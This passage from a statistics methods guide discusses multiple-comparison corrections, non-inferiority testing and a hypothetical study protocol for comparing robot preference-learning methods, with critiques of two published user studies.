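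Researchers can also have each participant teach several tasks with each method. This makes each person's average scores less noisy and usually makes the standardised difference larger. The statistical test must still treat the person, not each task or answer, as the independent unit.

### Testing several outcomes

The chance of a false positive rises with the number of tests. If there are no real differences, six independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With three tests, the threshold drops to 0.0167, and a study needs almost 70 people instead of 52 to detect a difference of 0.4.

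Holm's correction gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction but can detect more real differences. It starts by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. If that result is significant, it compares the next smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of remaining tests, and so on. Once a result is not significant, all the remaining ones are treated as not significant too.

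*Improving through Interaction* compared CMA-ES-IG with two other methods on three opinions, which makes six tests:

| Test | p-value | Holm's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation, compared with information gain | 0.009 | 0.0083 |
| Ranking, compared with information gain | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| Ease, compared with CMA-ES | 0.016 | 0.0125 |
| Ranking, compared with CMA-ES | 0.022 | 0.0167 |
| Adaptation, compared with CMA-ES | 0.033 | 0.025 |
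| Ease, compared with information gain | Not significant | 0.050 |

The first p-value is slightly above its threshold, so none of the six results is significant after correction. But the paper's hypotheses covered only four of these comparisons: adaptation against information gain, ease against CMA-ES, and ranking against both. With four tests, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, and all four results are significant. The two ranking results are also significant when corrected as a separate family.

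Either correction is legitimate if researchers choose it before seeing the p-values. If they publish their list of main tests before collecting data, readers can check which family of tests they planned. Tests not on the list can still suggest ideas for later studies.

In the *FARPLS* questionnaire, eight of the 13 questions about the difficulties of labelling had significant results, but only two remain significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. On those two, people said that the system gave them feedback and helped them identify important features. FARPLS was visibly designed to do both, so these answers mostly confirm that people noticed what it displayed.

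### "No significant difference" is not equality

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a large one. Lyu and colleagues found no significant difference in mental challenge (p = 0.44) and concluded that the extra features did not affect it. Their averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference from 1.2 points lower with FARPLS to 0.7 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7. An increase of 0.7 could matter to someone who labels videos all day.

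A non-inferiority test is used to check whether a method is worse by more than an acceptable amount, called the margin. Researchers choose the margin before the study, then see whether the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. FARPLS would have passed with a margin of 1 point of added mental challenge, but the result would have been inconclusive with a margin of half a point.

The margin has to suit each measure. *Improving through Interaction* used 0.03 for both alignment and regret in its simulated tasks, calling this a difference users would be unlikely to notice. But when a simulated user chose a robot's face, regret was 0.015 with CMA-ES-IG and 0.005 with information gain, a threefold difference that was well within the margin.

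The paper's regret figures for the voice task are inconsistent, as are its alignment figures. In the main results, regret is 0.082 for CMA-ES-IG and 0.017 for information gain. The gap is more than twice the margin, so a non-inferiority test on these figures couldn't pass.

### A worked protocol

The CMA-ES-IG study did not establish whether people had preferred a method that learned less about them. To address this, the hypothetical study below would compare CMA-ES-IG with information gain on all four outcomes. It would test the claim that CMA-ES-IG makes teaching easier without a meaningful loss on the other outcomes.

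Both methods choose from the same recorded motions of a robot arm handing over a cup, and both ask users to rank three motions at a time. They use the same features, program for learning the weights, screen and instructions. Before the study, the researchers try the same number of settings for each method with simulated users, freeze the chosen settings, and publish the tests, margins and exclusion rules.

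**Participants.** With four outcomes, the Bonferroni significance threshold is 0.0125. At that threshold, detecting a standardised difference of 0.4 requires about 73 people. The researchers continue until 74 people have completed the study, 37 in each order. They recruit people who might use such a robot, including some with limited mobility.

After a practice round, each participant answers 15 questions with one method, takes a break, and answers 15 with the other. The program saves its reward estimate and the time after every answer, so the researchers can also compare the methods after equal amounts of time. Participants rate ease of use after each session, before they see what the robot has learned.

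To test the learned rewards, each person also compares 40 random pairs of motions that neither method chose, half before the two sessions and half afterwards. Five pairs appear twice to measure consistency. After that, the robot performs the best motion under each learned reward in two new scenes, in random order and without labels, and the person rates each motion from 1 to 9.

The researchers calculate a 98.75% confidence interval for each outcome, which matches the threshold of 0.0125. They express every difference so that a positive number favours CMA-ES-IG, and apply these rules:

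- **Better:** the whole interval is above zero.
- **Worse:** the whole interval is below zero.
- **No meaningful loss:** the interval includes zero but rules out a loss larger than the margin.
- **Undecided:** the interval includes both zero and losses larger than the margin.

The researchers will recommend CMA-ES-IG for general use only if it is better on at least one outcome and not meaningfully worse on the others. If it is better on one outcome and worse on another, they will report the trade-off in the original units. If the results for any outcome are inconclusive, they will say so rather than treat the methods as equal.

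Suppose the results are as follows:

| Outcome | Measure | Margin | Difference (interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | Correct predictions, percentage points | 5 | -6 (-9.7 to -2.3) | Worse |
| Behaviour | Rating of the motions, 1 to 9 | 0.5 | 0.2 (-0.2 to 0.6) | No meaningful loss |
| Training effort | Minutes saved, including waiting | 1 | 0.4 (-0.3 to 1.1) | No meaningful loss |
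| User experience | Ease of use, 0 to 8 | 0.4 | 0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) | Better |

The claim fails because CMA-ES-IG made teaching easier but predicted people's choices less accurately. Participants liked the resulting motions about equally, so someone who needs a robot only for similar handovers might reasonably choose CMA-ES-IG. Someone who plans to reuse the reward for other tasks has more reason to choose information gain.

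Combining the outcomes into one score would hide this choice. If one point of ease is worth ten percentage points of accuracy, the gain in ease cancels the loss in accuracy. If it is worth five, information gain scores higher on these two outcomes, and at twenty, CMA-ES-IG does. The right value depends on what the robot is for and who has to teach it, so the study can't determine it.
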